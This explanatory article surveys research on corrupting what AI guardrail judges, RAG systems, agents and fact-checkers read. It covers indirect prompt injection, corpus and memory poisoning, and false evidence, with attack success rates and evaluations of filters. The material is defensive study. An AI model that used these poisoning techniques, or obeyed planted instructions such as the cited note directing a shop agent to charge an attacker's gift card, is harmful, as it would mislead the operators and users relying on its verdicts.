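# Poisoned inputs to AI guardrail judges: retrieved documents, hidden instructions and corrupted data

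## What a guardrail judge is and what it reads

A guardrail judge is a language model that checks a request, an answer or an action against a policy and returns a verdict. Companies use these judges alongside other language models. For example, a chatbot drafts an answer, and a second model decides whether it can be sent. The policy might forbid help with weapons or limit the refunds that a shop's software can pay.

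A judge's evaluation context is everything it reads to reach a verdict: the policy, the request, the proposed answer or action, and any supporting data. The supporting data often comes from web pages, shared document collections or other software, and outsiders can write to many of these sources. Untrusted content is text that someone other than the operator or the user could have written or changed. A judge can apply its policy correctly and still reach a wrong verdict if untrusted content misleads it about the facts.

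### Requests, answers and actions

*RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) defines the two basic kinds of judge. An input guardrail reads the user's query before the main model answers it and labels the query safe or unsafe. An output guardrail runs after the main model has responded and applies the same two labels to the query and response together. It needs the query because a reply like "yes, twice a day" means little on its own. Strictly speaking, both guardrails return a probability for each label, since a language model can give different answers to the same input on different runs.

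The policy does not appear in these formulas, and in older safety classifiers it does not appear in the input either. Developers train those classifiers on thousands of labelled examples, and the classifier learns the rule behind the labels indirectly. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes a judge that takes two inputs at once, a policy written by the developer and the content to classify, and returns a conclusion with its reasoning. This lets the developer change the policy without retraining the judge. It also makes the policy one more piece of text in the context, next to the content it governs.

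Judges that approve actions have more to read. An agent is a language model that acts through software tools, for instance by querying a database or issuing a payment, and each request to a tool is a tool call. *AgentPolicyForge* (Shang, Du and colleagues, 2026) defines a judge that checks a tool call before it runs. The judge reads five things: the user's request, the proposed call, the policy, the visible state of the system before the action, and the tool's schema, a description of the arguments the tool accepts. A call can break the policy by using a forbidden tool, by accessing a record that the policy does not allow, or by failing a condition, such as a $500 limit on transfers. The judge can recognize a forbidden tool by its name. To detect the other breaches, it needs facts about the account, the record or the amount, and it has only the facts in its context.

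Judges of this kind are widely used. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes one for the coding agent Codex, which works inside a sandbox, an area of the computer with limited access to files and the network. When Codex needs to act outside the sandbox, a second agent decides in place of a person whether to allow it. This agent reads a compact transcript that typically includes the user's messages, Codex's updates, relevant tool calls and their outputs, and the exact action to be approved. It does not see Codex's hidden reasoning. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a comparable check is the default for new sessions of the company's own coding agent on most plans.

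One system can use several judges. Cloudera's *LLM judge in Guardrails*, a product manual, lists four things a judge can check: the user's message, the final answer, a tool call before it runs, and a tool's result before the main model reads it. Each judge scores the text against weighted criteria, and the system blocks anything that scores below a set threshold.

### Retrieval

Many systems answer from documents that the main model never saw in training, or that have changed since. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system searches a document collection and gives the best matches to a model along with the question. In the formal version from She and colleagues, a retriever picks k documents, d₁ to dₖ, and a template T joins them to the query:

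x′ = T(x, d₁, …, dₖ)

The main model then answers x′ instead of x. Depending on the system's layout, the judge may read only the bare query x or the combined text x′, which includes all k documents. In the second case, an output judge reads (x′, y).

In the second layout, anyone who can add a document to the collection might get the judge to read their text. Corpus poisoning means adding false or hostile documents to the collection a system retrieves from. The attacker does not need to change the model, the policy or the user's question.

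### The context of a refund agent

Suppose an online shop runs an agent that handles refunds, and a judge approves each refund before the money moves. The shop's policy allows refunds within 30 days of delivery, to the original payment card. A customer writes in about a pair of headphones. The judge's context might then look like this:

| Part of the context | What it holds | Who can write to it |
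|---|---|---|
| Policy | The 30-day rule and the rule about the card | The shop's staff |
| Customer's message | A request for the money back | The customer, or anyone who has broken into the account |
| Order record | Item, price, delivery date, delivery notes | The shop's staff and software; the courier, whose scan sets the delivery date; the customer, who typed the notes |
| Retrieved help page | Advice on returns | Support staff; also suppliers or forum members, if the shop's search covers their pages |
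| Tool result | The reply from the courier's tracking service | The courier, and anyone whose text the service passes on |
| Proposed refund | An amount and a destination | The agent, after reading the other parts |

The shop fully controls only the policy. Customers can lie, but their messages don't count as untrusted content here because the customer is the user. Two fields in the order record come from other people, even though the record looks like the shop's own data. The agent writes the proposed refund, so anyone who has managed to steer the agent has also influenced the proposal.

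Researchers differ on which parts of a judge's input they treat as safe. Shang and colleagues assume that the attacker controls the request but cannot alter the policy, the schema or the visible state. That assumption is sensible for testing whether a judge applies rules well, but it leaves out most of the inputs in the table. In *LEANGUARD*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) trust much less. Their system guards shop agents, among others, with formal rules instead of a language model. It treats the agent's proposed call as untrusted and takes its facts from a snapshot of the shop's database, a journal of earlier events and a confirmation that the customer gives on a trusted screen. It does not count text in a tool's output as evidence. Their guarantee still holds only "if observations faithfully reflect the authoritative environment". For example, if the courier scanned the parcel on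 the wrong day and the database stored that date, the snapshot will contain the wrong date too.

Some designs go further and withhold most of these parts from the judge. If a judge does read them, the text can do harm in several ways, and the remedies differ.

### Instructions, false evidence and distraction

The first danger is that the help page might contain a sentence telling any model that reads it what verdict to give, and the judge might obey. This is indirect prompt injection, which means placing instructions in content that a model will read as data, so that the model follows them. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the name. The term "prompt injection" dated only from 2022, and people had mostly pictured a malicious user typing into the system directly. Greshake and colleagues pointed out that retrieval blurs the line between data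 and instructions. An attacker with no access to the system can leave text where the system is likely to find it, and the person harmed may be an ordinary user.

False evidence consists of untrue statements that lead a model to a wrong conclusion, and it contains no instructions. If the tracking service reports a delivery date three weeks later than the real one, a judge that applies the 30-day rule perfectly will approve a refund that the policy forbids. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) warns that hostile data can corrupt what an agent does, for example through the arguments of a tool call, even when the agent follows no outside instructions. A filter that looks for commands will not detect false evidence. The default criteria for Cloudera's tool-result judge cover hostile instructions, malicious content and phishing links, but not whether the result is true.

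The same text can contain both an instruction and a claim presented as fact. In an example from Sankar and colleagues, a note planted in a tool's output instructs a shop agent to charge an attacker's gift card, and the agent does so. The note also includes a claim that the customer has already agreed, which a judge reading it might believe.

Accurate text can also mislead a judge, even when nobody intends harm. The shop's search might return a correct page about exchanging shoes because it shares a few words with the customer's message, and the extra material might change the verdict. She et al. study this case and distinguish it from corpus poisoning because it involves no attacker. They require a robust input judge to satisfy g(x) = g(x′) for every query, so that harmless documents never change the label. This requirement makes sense for a judge of harmful requests, because an encyclopedia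 article has no bearing on whether a request is harmful. It would be wrong to apply it to everything the refund judge reads, because the delivery date should change that judge's verdict even though the page about shoes should not. The refund judge therefore has to work out which parts of its context matter before it can ignore the rest.

### Poisoned training data and poisoned reading matter

"Poisoning" has an older meaning in machine learning. In a taxonomy of attacks, the US standards institute NIST (2025) describes poisoning as requiring control over the training process, and therefore considers it difficult to carry out in the real world. Its examples include attacks on two systems that kept learning from whatever the public sent them. One was Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from conversations on Twitter in 2016 and that the company withdrew within a day. The other was Gmail's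 spam filter, which attackers tried to mislead in campaigns of millions of emails.

Training-time poisoning uses bad examples to change a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. A judge with poisoned weights may then fail even when its context is clean. Repairing the model is laborious. NIST lists pruning parts of the network, retraining it and fine-tuning it (training it further on selected examples).

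Reading-time poisoning corrupts what the judge reads and leaves its weights unchanged. It includes indirect prompt injection, false tool results and, despite its name, corpus poisoning. The attacker needs only write access to something the system will read, and anyone can publish a web page or post on an open forum. If the operator removes the bad document, it will not affect later verdicts.

That last point has an exception. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) sorts attacks by how long they take to act. Some work within a single model call, some work within a session, and others sit in the weights or the training data. Attacks through an agent's long-term memory fall in between. The agent reads a hostile document, saves something from it, and acts on the saved note weeks later in an unrelated task, even if the document has since been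 deleted. An operator who trains a judge on its own past cases could blur the division further, because a poisoned context from one month would become a training example the next.

### Why nothing keeps instructions and data apart

Ordinary software can keep commands and data apart. A programmer can fix a database command first and pass in the customer's text separately, so that the database engine never interprets the text as a command. Processors protect memory similarly. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) gives the standard example, in which the operating system marks a region of memory as writable or executable, but not both.

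A language model takes all its input as a single sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and only predicts the next token. The policy, the customer's message and the help page therefore all arrive in the same stream. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, attributes the missing barrier between instructions and data to this design. Unlike a database language, natural language has no grammar that separates commands from values, as *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) points out, and models learn in training to follow instructions wherever they appear.

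Before a model processes a token, it looks up a list of numbers for it, called an embedding. Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025) note in *ASIDE* that a conventional model uses the same embedding for a token wherever it appears. The word "approve" therefore gets identical numbers in the shop's policy and in a stranger's forum post, and the model has to infer from the surrounding text whether to carry out a sentence or merely process it. Developers can help by putting labels and markers around the untrusted parts. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) calls these useful engineering practices that don't create a hard security boundary.

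Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, offer a proof that the problem cannot go away entirely in models built like this. Imagine an ideal observer who sees one of the model's internal representations and has to say whether it came from trusted or untrusted text, when both are equally likely. The lowest error rate the observer can reach is

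½ (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how far apart the two sets of representations are. It is 1 if they never overlap and 0 if they are identical, so any overlap leaves some error. For raw embeddings the overlap is certain, because instructions and data share words like "the" and "should". For the deeper layers, where the model has mixed in information about position and neighbouring words, Pant and colleagues assume an overlap and do not prove one. This seems the weak spot in the argument, as those layers are where a well-trained model would do most of its sorting. The theorem is also about guarantees. It rules out perfect prevention inside the model and gives no estimate of how often a particular judge will fail, and it exempts systems in which something outside the model makes the decision.

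Zverev and colleagues try to build the missing mark into the model. They apply a fixed rotation to the embedding of every token that counts as data, so the same word is represented differently depending on whether it is data, from the first layer onward. The application has to know in advance which text is data, as an email program does with incoming mail. The refund system could also mark the help page and the tool result as data before the judge reads them. But a false delivery date in the tool result would be correctly marked as data, and the judge would still count the 30 days from the wrong day.

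## A few poisoned documents in a large document collection

False text can mislead a model only if the model reads it. In a retrieval system, the text has to outrank nearly everything else in a collection that may hold millions of documents. In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024; published at USENIX Security 2025) measured how hard this is. They tested whether an attacker can choose a question and a wrong answer, add a handful of texts to the collection, and get a RAG system to give that answer.

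### The PoisonedRAG experiment

The attacker in this study can add texts to the collection but cannot read it or send queries to the language model. In the black-box setting, the attacker also knows nothing about the retriever, while in the white-box setting, the attacker has the retriever's parameters. The black-box results are the ones to look at first because that setting requires less knowledge of the retriever.

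Zou and colleagues used three public question sets, each with its own text collection. Natural Questions has 2,681,468 texts and HotpotQA has 5,233,329, both from Wikipedia, and MS-MARCO has 8,841,823 from the wider web. From each set they drew 100 target questions with short factual answers, had GPT-4 invent a wrong answer to each, and added five false texts per question to the collection. The system retrieved five texts for each question, and PaLM 2, a Google model, answered from them. On the clean collections, the system answered 70% of the Natural Questions targets correctly, 80% for HotpotQA and 83% for MS-MARCO.

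With the false texts in place, PaLM 2 gave the attacker's answer to 97% of the targeted questions from Natural Questions, 99% from HotpotQA and 91% from MS-MARCO. These percentages are attack success rates, the share of targeted cases in which the system gives the output the attacker wanted. The researchers also tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, two sizes of LLaMA-2 and three sizes of Vicuna. On Natural Questions, the rate was between 88% and 97% for all eight models, which date from 2023 or earlier.

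A program counted an attack as successful whenever the wrong answer appeared anywhere in the output. This slightly favors the attacker, since a model can mention the wrong answer and then correct it. When the researchers read the answers themselves, the success rate against GPT-4 fell from 97% to 92%, and the rate against PaLM 2 rose to 98%.

More elaborate systems resisted a little better. Self-RAG and CRAG, which try to confirm that retrieved texts are relevant before relying on them, still gave the attacker's answer 73% to 87% of the time. The false texts were relevant, so they could pass a relevance check. An agent that could search several times before answering gave the attacker's answer to 72% of the targeted questions from Natural Questions, 58% from HotpotQA and 52% from MS-MARCO.

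### Why five texts are enough

Five false texts are a tiny part of the Natural Questions collection:

5 / (2,681,468 + 5) ≈ 0.0000019, or about 0.0002%

The model reads only the five texts that the retriever passes on, so the share of false texts among those five is what can affect the answer. In the Natural Questions test, false texts made up 0.0002% of the collection but filled an average of 4.8 of the five retrieved places, or 96%.

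The two shares differ because the retriever ranks texts by how well they match the question. It returns a false text if fewer than k other texts match better, so adding a million articles on unrelated subjects doesn't displace it. Zou and colleagues also ran the test on a copy of English Wikipedia split into 21,015,324 passages, nearly eight times as many texts. Five texts made up about 0.00002% of that collection, and the success rate for the Natural Questions targets fell from 97% to 95%.

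They also fixed the number of false texts among the five and measured how often the attack worked:

| False texts among the five | Share of what the model reads | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS-MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 48% | 54% | 44% |
| 2 | 40% | 76% | 64% | 65% |
| 3 | 60% | 84% | 78% | 84% |
| 4 | 80% | 90% | 88% | 93% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 99% |

The top row is surprising because a single false text determined the answer about half the time against four clean ones. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) offer a partial explanation in *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. They ran 50 questions from Natural Questions through a clean system and had GPT-4o-mini count how many of the five retrieved texts were relevant. For most questions, fewer than three were. A single false text therefore often competes with only one or two texts that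 support the right answer, and the rest are irrelevant.

Filling most of the retrieved results doesn't help an attacker if the planted text is meaningless. Zou and colleagues also tested an older attack that plants strings of random characters. These strings made up almost all the results retrieved for the Natural Questions targets, but the model gave the attacker's answer to only 1% of the questions.

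The paper tests four defences. Removing duplicates changed nothing, because the false texts were all different. A filter based on perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text, also failed. The false texts read like ordinary prose, so a filter strict enough to catch most of them also removed a large fraction of the clean texts. Rephrasing each question before the search lowered the attack's success rate from 97% to 87% on Natural Questions, from 99% to 93% on HotpotQA and from 91% to 79% on MS-MARCO.

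Retrieving 50 texts instead of five was the most effective defence tested. It cut the attack's success rate on HotpotQA from 99% to 41%, which is still high given that the five false texts then made up at most a tenth of what the model read. The model also has to read ten times as much, and Zou and colleagues found that the success rate rises again if the attacker adds more texts. Some later defences instead try to limit how much a few documents can influence an answer.

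### Only the targeted questions change

These success rates apply to the questions the attacker picked. When Zou and colleagues tested 1,000 other questions on the poisoned Natural Questions collection, the system retrieved the false texts for 0.3% of them, and none of the answers changed. In the white-box setting, it retrieved the texts for 0.9% of the questions, and 0.4% of the answers changed. An attacker who wants to corrupt a thousand unrelated answers therefore needs roughly a thousand times as many texts as for one.

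The poisoning is also hard to notice because it affects only the targeted questions. A random sample of test questions is unlikely to include one of these, so an operator who tests the system this way will probably see normal accuracy.

*Hidden in Memory* (2026) reports a similar pattern for notes that agents save and consult later. In one of its tests, the memory system retrieved a poisoned note for 90% to 95% of queries close to the note's subject, depending on the model, and for 3% to 8% of distant ones.

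### One document per question

Zhang and colleagues consider five texts per question unrealistic because placing that many takes effort and raises the risk of detection. Their attack, CorruptRAG, adds only one. They tested two versions of it on four GPT models, and the success rate on Natural Questions ranged from 85% to 97%. PoisonedRAG, when limited to one text, had a success rate of 52% to 69% on the same models in the black-box setting.

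CorruptRAG also shows that an attack's success doesn't depend only on the share of retrieved texts that are false. Its success rate hardly changed when the researchers raised the number of retrieved texts from five to 30, although only one of the 30 was false. A defence called correct knowledge expansion, a stronger form of retrieving more texts, cut the success rate of one-text PoisonedRAG from 69% to 14% but left CorruptRAG's at about 80%. A false text must be retrieved to have any effect, but its influence on the language model then depends largely on its content, and one text can outweigh many others if it is more persuasive.

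*ToxicRAG* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports another attack that uses one poisoned document per question. The attack succeeded 61% to 91% of the time across three question sets and four fairly small models (4 to 8 billion parameters).

### Do laboratory tests overstate the risk?

These experiments can be criticised for making the attack too easy. Some evidence supports each of three objections: the collections may be smaller than real ones, the attacker knows the exact question in advance, and the false text enters the collection in one piece.

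The complaint about size applies best to ToxicRAG. The original Natural Questions collection has 2.7 million texts, but Lu and colleagues indexed only the 115 to 127 clean passages that belonged to their target questions, then added 100 false documents. False documents made up about 45% of the resulting collection and filled 47% of the retrieved places, so this test reveals little about how often a few false documents would be retrieved from a large collection. The MS-MARCO version was more demanding, with 9,139 clean passages. At least one false document reached the top five for only 66% of its questions, and the attack succeeded for 61% to 63%. Lu and colleagues warn against reading their figures as results for the full collections. PoisonedRAG does not have this problem, because its tests searched the full collections and then a much larger one.

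*Confundo* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examines the other two complaints. Real systems usually split a document into chunks, often of about a hundred words, and index each chunk separately. If a split falls in the middle of the false text, each half may match the question poorly or no longer convey the false claim. Hu and colleagues found that ordinary splitting sharply weakened earlier attacks, including PoisonedRAG. Many earlier tests had missed this because their documents were too short to split.

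Users also word their questions in their own way, and in the same study, rewording the questions reduced the earlier attacks' success by a further 40% to 50%. PoisonedRAG reported a much smaller drop of about ten points. The difference may come from the number of planted texts, since Zou and colleagues planted five per question and Hu and colleagues planted one, but neither paper tests this.

Hu and colleagues then built an attack that accounts for both effects. On questions about the Harry Potter books, with Llama 3 8B answering from three retrieved chunks, one short text per question succeeded 88% of the time, compared with 54% for the best earlier attack. Rewording the questions reduced the new attack's success rate by only 7%. Across several other answering models, including Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, the rate stayed between 86% and 92%. The study's strongest rephrasing defence, which reworded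 both the question and the retrieved text, lowered the rate from 88% to 73%. So the older figures are probably too high for a typical deployed system, but an attacker who plans for such a system can regain most of the lost success rate.

The rates also vary widely depending on who runs the test. CorruptRAG succeeded 85% to 97% of the time on Natural Questions in its original paper, but 47% to 77% of the time when Lu and colleagues used it as a comparison. Lu and colleagues used smaller models, a different collection and a stricter scoring rule, which excluded successes where the system had already given the wrong answer before the attack. A figure such as 97% describes one attack in one set-up and is not a reliable estimate for another system.

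All of these experiments also rest on the assumption that the attacker can add a text to the collection. This is realistic for public sources. Zou and colleagues cite an earlier, conservative estimate that an attacker could maliciously edit 6.5% of Wikipedia's documents. To add a text to a company's internal help pages, however, the attacker may need an insider or a careless import from outside.

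### Agents that act on what they retrieve

Agents also retrieve information, often from records of how they or others handled similar tasks. *AgentPoison* (Chen, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) poisoned the knowledge bases and memories of a driving agent, a question-answering agent and a health-records agent. They report that poisoning less than 0.1% of the entries gave an average attack success rate above 80% and lowered performance on normal requests by no more than 1%.

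The paper's introduction gives two figures behind that headline number. The agents retrieved the poisoned entries 82% of the time, and the attack achieved its final aim 63% of the time. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) reports these results more exactly as 81.2% and 62.6%. The lower figure is the relevant one for anyone worried about what an agent does. The attack also works only if the user's instruction contains a particular trigger phrase, which an ordinary user is unlikely to type by chance. The attacker therefore needs some influence over the request as well as the collection.

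The survey describes MINJA, a later attack that doesn't require write access. The attacker only sends the agent ordinary queries, and the agent itself stores the harmful records. The attack succeeded 76.8% of the time on average.

In *Poisoned Playbooks*, Park, Choi and Nam (2026) studied agents that analyse security flaws in software. These agents rely on public write-ups by other researchers, and anyone can publish one. They added one false write-up to a collection of 8,651 and checked whether the agent's plan then depended on the false claim. They tested Claude Opus 4 and 4.6, GPT-5.3 and Gemini 3.0 Pro, all much newer than PaLM 2.

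The outcome depended on what else the agent could check. In a test on eleven real software flaws, Claude Opus 4.6 rejected the false claim for all three of the old, well-documented ones, including the 2021 Log4j flaw. The other eight became public after the model's training data ended. For seven of these, the false claim was about how the software behaves when it runs. The agent could not check this from the material it had, and it accepted all seven claims. It rejected the eighth, about the database Redis, because it knew enough about Redis to see the error. An earlier generation of the model had accepted that claim.

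Park and colleagues conclude that an agent resists a false claim if it can refute it from the material in front of it or from its own training, and otherwise tends to believe it. Better models know more, so they can refute more, but they still can't refute a claim when they lack the necessary facts. The explanation is plausible, though the evidence for it is a little circular. The researchers sorted the real flaws into categories partly by whether the agent had accepted the claim, so the perfect score for uncheckable claims partly reflects how they did the sorting. They also made some tests easier for the attacker by giving the agent the false write-up directly in some runs and removing competing correct write-ups in others.

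Telling the agent to separate claims it could verify from claims it could not reduced acceptance from 100% to zero or close to it in five test cases, all of which gave the agent source code to fall back on. Retrieving several sources helped when a correct one existed, but there may be no correct source yet for a newly disclosed flaw.

### From answers to verdicts

Most of these studies measured answers rather than verdicts. None of them gave a guardrail judge a policy and a proposed action and counted its wrong decisions, so their success rates don't estimate how often a judge would fail. A judge might be easier to mislead than a question-answering system, because it often chooses between only two labels and the attacker just needs it to choose the other one. It might also be harder to mislead, because it reads the request, the proposed action and perhaps a database record alongside the retrieved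 texts, and any of these could contradict the false text.

A few results involve tasks closer to judging. In a side experiment by Zou and colleagues, a model had to say whether retrieved texts supported or refuted a claim, and it gave the attacker's chosen verdict for 97% of the targeted claims. Park and colleagues saw agents dismiss real security flaws as harmless, which is the same kind of error as a judge letting a dangerous action through.

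Zhang and colleagues tested a defence that closely resembles a judge. A language model checked for attacks, using a method that other researchers had designed to detect planted instructions. It caught 95% of the attacks that used instructions and raised false alarms on 1% of clean cases. Against CorruptRAG, it caught 10% and raised false alarms on 20%, so it was more likely to flag a clean case than a poisoned one. The experiment measured whether the checker could spot an attack, but not whether the false text changed the checker's own factual judgements.

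Poisoning affects only the targeted questions, which limits the damage to a chatbot that gets a different question from every user. A judge may be less protected, because its questions are much the same in every case. The refund judge, for example, always needs the return period and the delivery date. If the shop's system searches its help pages for the return period each time, the search terms will hardly vary, and one false page could affect thousands of refunds. The question would also be easy for an attacker to guess.

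The refund judge would also have difficulty refuting a false claim. Its training data may include the dangers of a chemical, but not when a courier delivered a pair of headphones. Like the security agent faced with a new flaw, the judge can't rely on its training here, so it depends on whatever second source the shop can provide.

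## Fact-checking models given false evidence

An automated fact-checker resembles a guardrail judge more than a question-answering system does. It receives a claim, searches a collection for relevant passages, and returns a verdict, usually "supported", "refuted", or "not enough information", with a written justification. Experiments on fact-checkers therefore measure how often false text reverses a decision, including when the model also has genuine evidence.

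### The ADMIT experiment

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *ADMIT*, added one to five false passages per claim to the collections used by four public benchmarks. The collections for FEVER (general knowledge) and Climate-FEVER (climate change) contain 5.4 million passages each, while those for HealthVer (health) and SciFact (science) contain about 7,000 and 5,000. From each benchmark, they took 100 claims that GPT-4o had judged correctly from clean evidence, half of them true and half false. The simulated attacker could not see the retriever or the fact-checking model, or remove or change any genuine passage.

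An attack counted as successful only if it turned "supported" into "refuted" or the reverse. This standard is strict because it treats a change to "not enough information" as a failed attack. In one FEVER test with GPT-4o, counting those changes as successes would have raised the success rate from 81% to 91%.

With five false passages per claim, the attack's average success rate across 11 models was 86% when the system retrieved five passages, all of which could be false, and 75% when it retrieved ten, at least half of which were genuine. A single false passage among FEVER's 5.4 million was enough to reverse 58% of LLaMA 3.3 70B's verdicts.

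Wu and colleagues prepared the passages using only GPT-4o, but the passages also worked on the other ten models. The rates for those ten may be slightly high, because they screened the claims only with GPT-4o, and another model might have got some of them wrong without any attack.

### False evidence and embedded instructions

Wu and colleagues also tried older attacks on the same claims. One plants passages containing instructions to give a particular verdict. Another adapts PoisonedRAG, the attack on question-answering systems described earlier, and uses only false statements. The table shows the lowest and highest success rates across the four benchmarks, with ten passages retrieved and five added.

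| Fact-checking model | Embedded instructions | False evidence (adapted PoisonedRAG) | False evidence (ADMIT) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5–11% | 43–75% | 59–82% |
| o1-mini | 8–19% | 46–56% | 59–66% |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 14–36% | 45–65% | 73–85% |

Most of the instructions did not change GPT-4o's verdicts, but much of the false evidence did. For LLaMA, the gap between the two attacks depended on the number of added passages. With one added passage, instructions reversed 31% to 50% of its verdicts, and false evidence from PoisonedRAG reversed 37% to 58%. Adding more instructions generally made them less effective, while adding more false evidence generally helped the attacker.

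Part of the gap may come from the search. An instruction resembles the claim less than a false news report does, so the retriever may rank it lower, but Wu and colleagues do not report how often it returned the instructions. *FACT2FICTION* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports this for tests using GPT-4o-mini. Instructions did better than plain false evidence against a simple fact-checker, where the retriever returned the two about equally often. Instructions made up 50% of the retrieved evidence and reversed 35% of the verdicts, while plain false evidence made up 52% and reversed 26%. Instructions did worse against the study's two more elaborate fact-checkers, where the retriever also returned them less often.

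Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *GPE*, removed search from the comparison by giving each fact-checker exactly three documents per claim. They replaced none, one, two or all three with hostile ones. The 638 claims cover subjects from politics to medicine. The fact-checker had to choose the correct label from six, such as "mostly true" or "uncertain", which is difficult even with clean evidence. The table gives the share of correct labels for two fact-checkers built on GPT-5.4. One calls the model once. The other, STEEL, works in stages and keeps the raw documents out of the final decision.

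| Hostile documents out of three | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single call, instructions | 50% | 41% | 8% | 2% |
| Single call, altered facts | 50% | 39% | 33% | 18% |
| STEEL, instructions | 54% | 53% | 53% | 43% |
| STEEL, altered facts | 54% | 33% | 17% | 6% |

When two of the three documents contained instructions, the single-call fact-checker nearly always gave a wrong label, although GPT-5.4 is much newer than GPT-4o. Recent models can therefore still be vulnerable to embedded instructions, which do appear on live web pages, even if ADMIT's results seem to suggest otherwise. The two studies also used different measures, since Wu and colleagues counted reversals to the attacker's verdict and Wang and colleagues counted every wrong label.

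STEEL's results are more relevant to filters because a filter that removed every instruction would, at best, make a fact-checker about as resistant to instructions as STEEL was with one or two hostile documents. Yet STEEL lost more accuracy to altered facts than the single-call version did. An instruction filter would treat documents with altered facts as clean, much as the detector in the CorruptRAG study missed most of the false evidence.

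An operator could filter out false content, but the filters Wu and colleagues tried were weak. A fake-news classifier flagged 53 of 2,000 false passages, along with two of 2,000 genuine ones. The best of 15 methods for spotting unusual text distinguished false FEVER passages from genuine ones with 68% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

### Justifications for false verdicts

A written justification may not be a reliable second check for a person reviewing the verdict. In ADMIT, the justification stated the false verdict in 100% of the successful attacks. That figure measures whether the justification and verdict agree, but not whether the argument supports the verdict, and sometimes it didn't. Some justifications included hedges, and in one FEVER case o1-mini returned "refuted" above an explanation that rejected the false passage and followed the genuine evidence.

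A reviewer could catch a mismatch like that one, but a coherent justification is harder to challenge because the model based both it and the verdict on the same poisoned passages. The reviewer would have to go back to the sources, which is the work the fact-checker was supposed to save.

Publishing justifications can also help an attacker. He et al. assumed an attacker who could read the system's explanation of a claim before adding any documents. Access to the explanation raised the attack's success rate by up to 12.4 percentage points when the attacker could add only a few documents. An operator who shows a guardrail judge's reasoning to everyone whose request it refuses would face the same trade-off between openness and security.

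### False sentences in the training evidence

In *Adversarial Robustness of Retrieval-Based Fact-Checking*, Qazi, McCrae and Nasir (2026) of the University of Galway trained a small language model, DeBERTa, to label the truth of claims using retrieved sentences. They used two benchmarks of real-world claims with evidence from web reports. RAWFC has three truth labels and about 248,000 evidence sentences, and LIAR-RAW has six labels and about 627,000 sentences.

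Five false sentences were added for each training claim, making up 3.1% of the RAWFC collection and 7.4% of LIAR-RAW. These sentences then took up to 35.2% of the places in the retrieved results. The model's F1 score fell by as much as 46.9% on LIAR-RAW, from 0.280 to 0.148, and by as much as 15.2% on RAWFC. F1 ranges from 0 to 1 and combines how often the model is right when it applies a label with how many of the items deserving that label it finds.

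These losses come from single training runs, and two runs of the same model can differ noticeably. A separate comparison in the paper, averaged over five runs, confirms the damage on LIAR-RAW, where F1 fell by about half with both retrieval models tested (from 0.271 to 0.140 and from 0.266 to 0.133). The loss on RAWFC is much less certain, because the average fell by only about 0.04 while scores in most settings varied by 0.02 to 0.05 from run to run.

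The false sentences also appeared only in the training evidence, and the researchers tested the finished model on clean evidence. The experiment therefore tests training-time poisoning, and the 46.9% does not estimate what happens when a judge reads a false document while making a decision. The result matters more to an operator who trains a judge on past cases.

### Filters that compare passages with one another

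Qazi and colleagues also built GLAD, a filter that looks for sentences that don't fit with the rest of the retrieved set. It gives each of the 20 sentences retrieved for a claim a two-part suspicion score and keeps the ten least suspicious.

The first part compares meanings. The retriever represents every sentence as a list of numbers, v, and the cosine of two lists is close to 1 when the sentences are about the same thing. For sentence i among k retrieved sentences, GLAD calculates the average similarity to all the others:

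coherence(i) = (1 / (k − 1)) × Σ cos(vᵢ, vⱼ), summed over every j other than i

Each sentence's suspicion score is 1 minus its average similarity to the other 19. An average of 0.8 gives a score of 0.2, and an average of 0.5 gives 0.5. The reasoning is that genuine reports about one event share facts and subject matter. A false sentence has to resemble the claim to be retrieved, but it contradicts the surrounding reports, so it should be slightly less similar to them.

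For the second part, GLAD sorts the sentences into three groups by vocabulary and treats the largest group as genuine. A sentence is more suspicious the further its wording is from that group's and the smaller its own group is. GLAD then rescales both parts to run from 0 to 1 and averages them. Used alone, the word comparison mostly removes genuine sentences, but adding it to the first part raised the detection rate in every test.

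GLAD removed 85% to 86% of the false sentences on RAWFC and 70% to 72% on LIAR-RAW. It always discards half of the sentences it receives, so discarding ten at random would already remove about 50% of the false ones. On LIAR-RAW, the filter still recovered 73% to 80% of the F1 lost to the attack. Without an attack, it changed F1 by at most 0.012, which is within the normal variation between runs.

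An earlier filter, RAGDefender, did much worse on the same data. Its reported detection rate was 94%, but Qazi and colleagues measured 27% to 38%, below the rate for random removal. In one setting, the fact-checker's average score was lower with RAGDefender than with no defence. They attribute the drop in detection to the unnatural text that earlier attacks produced, which was easy to tell apart from real evidence.

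RAGDefender's design suggests a more specific cause. Kim, Lee and Koo (2025), in *Rescuing the Unpoisoned*, assume that planted passages resemble one another because they all support the same wrong answer. Their filter estimates how many of the retrieved passages are false, then finds the most similar pairs and removes the passages that occur in them most often. This works well when an attacker plants near-copies. With four false passages for every genuine one, it cut an attack's success rate against Google's Gemini from 89% to 2%. In the Galway data, the false sentences for each claim differed from one another, while the genuine ones were about the same events. The most similar pairs were therefore probably genuine, in which case RAGDefender would have removed genuine evidence.

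He and colleagues saw a milder version of this effect. A filter that removes tight clusters cut PoisonedRAG's success rate against one fact-checker from 34% to 10%. It cut the success rate of their own attack, which used more varied documents, only from 42% to 26%.

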